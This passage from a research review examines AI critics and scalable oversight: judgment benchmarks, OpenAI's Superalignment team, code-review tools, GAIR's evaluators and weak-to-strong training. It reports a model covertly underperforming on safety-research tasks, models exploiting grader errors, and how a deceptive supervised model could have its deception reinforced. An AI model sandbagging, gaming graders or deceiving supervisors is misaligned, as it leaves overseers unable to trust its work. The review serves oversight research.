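Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest, but it didn't reliably help the other models.

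The human figure of 77% should also be read with care because it applies only to pairs that the team had selected for being clear-cut. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. On an ordinary pair of proposals, there may be no settled expert opinion for a model to match. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion.

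General ability didn't guarantee good judgment. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best performers on general tests of AI agents.

A model can also do badly at safety research for reasons other than poor judgment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes OpenAI findings that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, met about 10% of the hidden criteria on coding tasks presented as safety research and 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. It is unclear whether this would affect a choice between two proposals.

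Models also have trouble judging their own work. Kenton and colleagues cite 2024 research by Panickssery and colleagues on self-preference bias, the tendency of a language model to prefer its own output to other models' output. They suspected a similar bias in their debates, where Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest. This is a problem for systems in which one model is both author and critic, as in OpenAI's 2022 experiment, because the critic may share the author's preferences as well as its knowledge.

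### Training makes the evaluator's errors matter more

A model trained against an evaluator learns to exploit the evaluator's errors, so an error rate measured before training can be misleading. Suppose an evaluator wrongly approves 10% of bad answers in a test. After training, the evaluator may wrongly approve most of the bad answers the model still gives. The problem is likely to be worse when the model is more capable than the evaluator, because the model can make errors that the evaluator cannot recognise.

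Users may already notice something like this. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression and doesn't establish the cause. The debate studies from 2024 and 2026 can't show how serious the problem is, because neither trained a model on its judges' verdicts.

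### A proof that needs no critic's opinion

In mathematics, a very weak evaluator can be enough. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, is an early example. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The program that checks Lean proofs has no mathematical insight and couldn't have solved any of the problems itself. It can still reject a persuasive but false proof, because each step either follows from the rules or doesn't, as with the failed clause in the 3-SAT puzzle. By contrast, the 64 checks that DeepSeekMath-V2 ran on a proof were judgments by the same model, so they could all miss the same error.

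Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. For AlphaProof, people translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. That is manageable for a contest problem, but it can be much harder for software, because the people who want a program often haven't said exactly what it should do. Tests can also fail to match the instructions they are meant to check. Elasky and colleagues found such cases in the transcripts of debates they ran on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and produced a corrected version.

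Critics are still needed for that kind of question, and for work that can't be turned into a proof or a test, such as legal memos and research plans. A useful critic could break a large judgment into smaller claims, some of which a person can check, such as whether a cited case exists or an experiment has a control group. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will do this for research proposals and experimental designs, but they haven't tested it. Someone would still have to weigh the claims that can't be checked. The models in *TASTE* did badly at this, and the researchers often disagreed.

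## What the laboratories said they were building, and how it was used

Experiments that measure how well an evaluator works reveal little about why a laboratory built it or how people used it. OpenAI's reasons are the easier ones to trace, because the company had publicly announced the aims of the team that built CriticGPT.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team with four years to work out how to get AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on the problem. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use a great deal of computing power to scale up its work.

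To train that system, someone would have to grade work that people find hard to evaluate. OpenAI proposed using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems "to provide a training signal", and called this scalable oversight. OpenAI therefore planned oversight and rewards together from the start, which makes it harder to sort evaluators by purpose.

McAleese and colleagues credit CriticGPT to the Superalignment team's scalable oversight group. They distinguish their work from research on self-correction, in which a model criticises its own answer to improve it. They write that scalable oversight is meant to make a human judge better at assessing answers, without necessarily making the model more capable. They also describe critiques as only the first step of recursive reward modeling, in which people use models they have already trained to help evaluate the next ones. They didn't know whether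 critiques would work for the later steps.

By the time the CriticGPT paper appeared in June 2024, the team no longer existed. Sutskever and Leike had left in May, and OpenAI had told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra computing power. According to one source, nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or something else.

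Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to his request for comment, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The founding announcement is good evidence of what CriticGPT's researchers wanted, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI was willing to fund.

### Where the critique researchers went

Leike joined Anthropic the same month. Fortune (2024) quoted his announcement that his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization (training strong models with weaker supervisors) and automated alignment research. In August, Fortune (2024) listed people who had left OpenAI, including Jeffrey Wu and Steven Bills, who had worked on the 2022 critique experiments, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, first author on the prover-verifier paper.

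Part of OpenAI's Superalignment plan continued at Anthropic, whose *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have language models do alignment research on weak-to-strong supervision. Nearly three years after OpenAI announced the plan, Anthropic still described scalable oversight as a subject discussed mostly in theory.

Maja Trębacz, another of CriticGPT's developers, was still at OpenAI in late 2025, working on its code-review tool. That tool is the best candidate for an example of an oversight method in everyday use.

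### Is any oversight method in production?

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that there was no documented case of frontier laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. However, Trębacz introduces her talk on OpenAI's code reviewer as being about "scalable oversight in practice".

The disagreement is mostly about what "scalable oversight" means. Bodkin and colleagues use a definition from Bowman's team at Anthropic, which concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Their example of progress is Google DeepMind's debate experiments. Trębacz uses the term to mean making sure that people's ability to verify code grows as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. OpenAI's reviewer fits her description, since engineers get its comments and decide what to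 do about them. The claim that no such method is in production seems right for debate and similar protocols, but it would be wrong if it covered every kind of AI help for human reviewers.

It is harder to say whether the reviewer improves oversight. Trębacz and colleagues report that over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive, and that fewer of the accepted code changes needed bug fixes later. But Trębacz says in her talk that people have started to rely on the review to verify their code. A team that treats a clean review as a guarantee may check less than it did before.

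Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. They also analyzed leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code increased while human review comments per line fell.

They propose audits in which independent auditors choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If nobody can, work on it stops until someone understands it.

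This is closer to the 2016 version of scalable oversight, where people can check any one piece of work but don't have time to check them all. An evaluator can help with that problem even if its only advantage is low cost. It can also make the problem worse if people rely on it instead of reading the code themselves.

### GAIR's mission, money and later work

GAIR states its aims much more broadly than the Superalignment team did. Its mission is to create generative AI that is "intelligent, ethical, transparent, and accountable" and aligned with human values, which could cover oversight, cheap evaluation or almost any other AI research.

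Sun and colleagues thank the Qingyuan Research Project, Shanghai AI Laboratory, China's national science foundation and Hong Kong's Research Grants Council for supporting MetaCritique. Shanghai AI Laboratory's own researchers worked on both CriticEval, which names scalable oversight as a goal, and CompassJudger, which is meant to save money on grading, so the laboratory's support for MetaCritique is also poor evidence of what that GAIR project was for.

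GAIR's later releases suggest that helping human supervisors was not its main focus. In 2025, the GAIR page featured a project on discovering new model architectures, a training dataset for scientific reasoning called MegaScience, and a benchmark called ResearcherBench. A later GAIR page lists daVinci-Dev, a family of models for software engineering, and AgencyBench, which tests AI agents on long, realistic tasks. These projects are mostly about building more capable models and measuring them. Pages like these promote a laboratory's newest work, so they can't show that GAIR gave up on critics.

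### How people used Auto-J and MetaCritique

GAIR's own *Reformatted Alignment* provides the clearest example of Auto-J in use. It describes ReAlign, a method that rewrites the answers in a training dataset into a format suited to each kind of task. For instance, a mathematics answer might get separate headings for the analysis, the solution and the result. ReAlign's 46 task categories follow the scheme GAIR had devised for Auto-J.

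The team then tested whether models trained on the rewritten answers gave better responses. For the AlpacaEval questions, it used GPT-3.5 and Auto-J as judges because GPT-4 was too expensive.

The six comparisons covered two models and three datasets. Rewriting the data helped in all six, according to GPT-3.5's verdicts. Auto-J's average rating rose in four cases, by at most 0.14 points out of 10, stayed the same in one, and fell from 4.93 to 4.81 in the other. That lower rating may have been accurate, because GPT-4's average score for the same model on MT-Bench also fell slightly, although the model's score on another benchmark rose.

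Auto-J was a slightly risky choice for this job because ReAlign mainly changes formatting, and Auto-J might have given formatting too much weight. It had learned from the judgments of GPT-4, which the team suspected of this weakness. When the team compared the readability of answers, people declared more ties than GPT-4 did. The gains in mathematics are more convincing because the team could check the final answers. One model's score on grade-school problems rose from 46.8% to 56.6%.

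Other papers, including Self-Judge and Prometheus 2, mostly used Auto-J as a baseline or its test set as a benchmark. MetaCritique's main published use was to rank critics, and GAIR cited that ranking as a reason to trust Auto-J. Safety-J also adopted a similar way of scoring critiques. Published papers show only part of how these models were used, because people can download an open model and use it to filter training data or choose answers without telling anyone.

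### Were GAIR's evaluators just for cheaper benchmarking?

Many of GAIR's reasons for building evaluators were about cost and convenience, as the ReAlign example suggests, but some were about helping people take part in evaluation, which someone who only wants a leaderboard has little need for. On the Auto-J project page, Li and colleagues promise critiques that "facilitate humans' involvement in the evaluation loop". Sun and colleagues hope for the same benefit from the explanations that accompany MetaCritique's labels.

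However, neither team tested whether the explanations helped anyone. On the project page, Li and colleagues give a benchmark for critiques, which ranks critics by how often GPT-4 prefers their critiques to ChatGPT's. Auto-J's critiques were preferred 73.7% of the time and GPT-4's 58.2%.

Most of GAIR's tests only measured agreement with other judges or ranked models. But Sun and colleagues also found that critiques with higher MetaCritique scores usually led to better revisions, which they saw as a sign that MetaCritique could help improve the alignment of existing models. The Safety-J team found that Safety-J's critiques helped another model make its answers safer. These experiments go beyond benchmarking because they test whether a critique is useful. But a model made the revisions in both cases, so the experiments support the third purpose, improving models, more directly than they support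 human oversight.

The strongest part of the case for cheap benchmarking is how the judges were actually used. In ReAlign, GAIR had a choice of judges and said it chose based on cost.

In July 2024, GAIR published a study of supervising models stronger than their supervisors, so the case is weakest if it depends on GAIR having had no interest in that problem.

### Weak-to-Strong Reasoning

The study built on earlier work by OpenAI's Superalignment team. In December 2023, the team had trained strong models on labels written by weaker ones, to imitate a future in which people supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. On some tasks, GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 after training on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2.

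Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) tried to extend this to multi-step mathematics problems in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*. They cite the worry that human supervision will become inadequate once AI exceeds human abilities, and use a small model to stand in for the limited human supervisor. Pengfei Liu had also worked on Auto-J and MetaCritique.

In the main experiments, the strong model was Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which received the questions without the correct answers. The weak models had been trained on a separate set of problems with solutions. The method has two stages.

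1. The weak model answers every question. The strong model looks at four of those answers as examples, then answers the questions itself. The team keeps the questions on which the two models agree and trains the strong model on them.
2. The improved strong model answers each question several times. If one answer is common enough, the team treats it as correct and trains the model to prefer solutions that reach it. One of the two solutions in each training pair always comes from the weak model.

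For example, in one question John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, who has 10. The weak model added 5 to 10 and got 15. The strong model repeatedly got 25, so it learned to prefer its own solution to the weak model's.

With Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma as the supervisor, the results on grade-school problems were as follows.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Weak model | 25.2% |
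| Strong model trained on all the weak model's answers | 29.0% |
| Strong model shown four weak answers, without training | 56.5% |
| Strong model after the first stage | 56.0% |
| Strong model after the second stage | 64.5% |

Most of the jump from 29.0% to 64.5% under weak supervision was available without any training. Showing the strong model four of the weak model's answers was enough to reach 56.5%. Yang and colleagues openly describe their goal as bringing out abilities that the strong model already has.

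The weak model did contribute in the second stage. In a test with a different weak model, pairs that included its solutions raised the strong model's score from 62.6% to 66.2%, while pairs made only from the strong model's solutions lowered it to 62.4%.

Results on harder competition problems were modest. After the first stage, the strong model solved 14% to 15% of them, depending on the supervisor. The second stage raised this rate by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points with one training method and lowered it by 1.4 to 2.6 points with another. On the two hardest levels, though, the better method outperformed training on correct solutions.

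The team also ran an experiment meant to be closer to future conditions, using a newer pair of Meta models and a very difficult set of questions called OlympicArena. The weak model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, answered 37 of the 313 test questions correctly. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on all the weak model's answers raised its score to 39, and the full method raised it to 49. The 10-question difference between the two methods is encouraging but could be partly luck.

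The label "strong" also slightly overstates the larger model's ability here. When prompted with examples, it got only 27 questions right, fewer than the smaller model supervising it. The smaller model had already learned to follow instructions, while the larger one hadn't yet had training to bring out its abilities.

The method has a more basic weakness as a form of oversight. In the first stage, an error that both models make counts as a correct answer. In the second, the strong model, which is the one being supervised, overrides the weak model when it is confident. That makes sense if the strong model is honest and usually right, but if it were confidently wrong or deceptive, the training would reinforce its errors or deception.

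The study's abstract ends with a second aim, improving AI reasoning. Similarly, the SCRIT team eventually dropped "scalable oversight" from its paper's title and emphasised better critiques of mathematics. Better reasoning and better oversight are compatible aims, but a method can improve reasoning without making anyone better able to supervise the AI.

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* shows that at least some people at GAIR cared about supervising stronger models. It reveals much less about Auto-J and MetaCritique, because its method doesn't use a judge or a critic, even though it addresses that problem directly.

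### What the laboratories released

GAIR, which had already released Auto-J, also released MetaCritique's data and a software package for running it. Sun and colleagues also tested a version that used open models instead of GPT-4 for the labelling. Its scores correlated with the gold scores at 0.73 for human-written critiques and 0.71 for model-written ones, compared with 0.84 and 0.89 for the GPT-4 version. People who couldn't pay for GPT-4 could therefore get a less accurate version of the same measurement.

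By September 2024, GAIR had 24 repositories on GitHub, including the code for *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*. Several used the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows others to modify the code and use it commercially.

This openness let outsiders find flaws. The Harbin-led team tested Auto-J, JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus on one another's data and showed that some of them transferred badly. Another team found that Auto-J did poorly on the harder LLMBar test. Anyone deciding whether to rely on one of these judges needs to know about such flaws. But a developer can also train a model against an open judge until the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

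OpenAI published CriticGPT's methods in detail, including the search procedure and many of its failures. It doesn't appear to have released the critic, its reward model or the tampered code. Almost all the questions and answers came from OpenAI's own RLHF pipeline, so outsiders couldn't rebuild the dataset either. McAleese and colleagues noted that attackers could use a strong bug finder, but they didn't think CriticGPT was good enough to make a significant difference to cybersecurity.

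This is hard to reconcile with the Superalignment announcement, in which OpenAI said it planned to share the results broadly and considered the safety of other companies' models an important part of the work. OpenAI had been more open before. Saunders and colleagues released their training datasets in 2022, and DeepCritic, a paper from a Chinese team, later built its critic from PRM800K, a dataset of human labels that OpenAI had made public.

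OpenAI kept CriticGPT's data private, which hindered research. The SCRIT team did not have the code that OpenAI's contractors had tampered with, so it compared its method with bugs planted by its own model.
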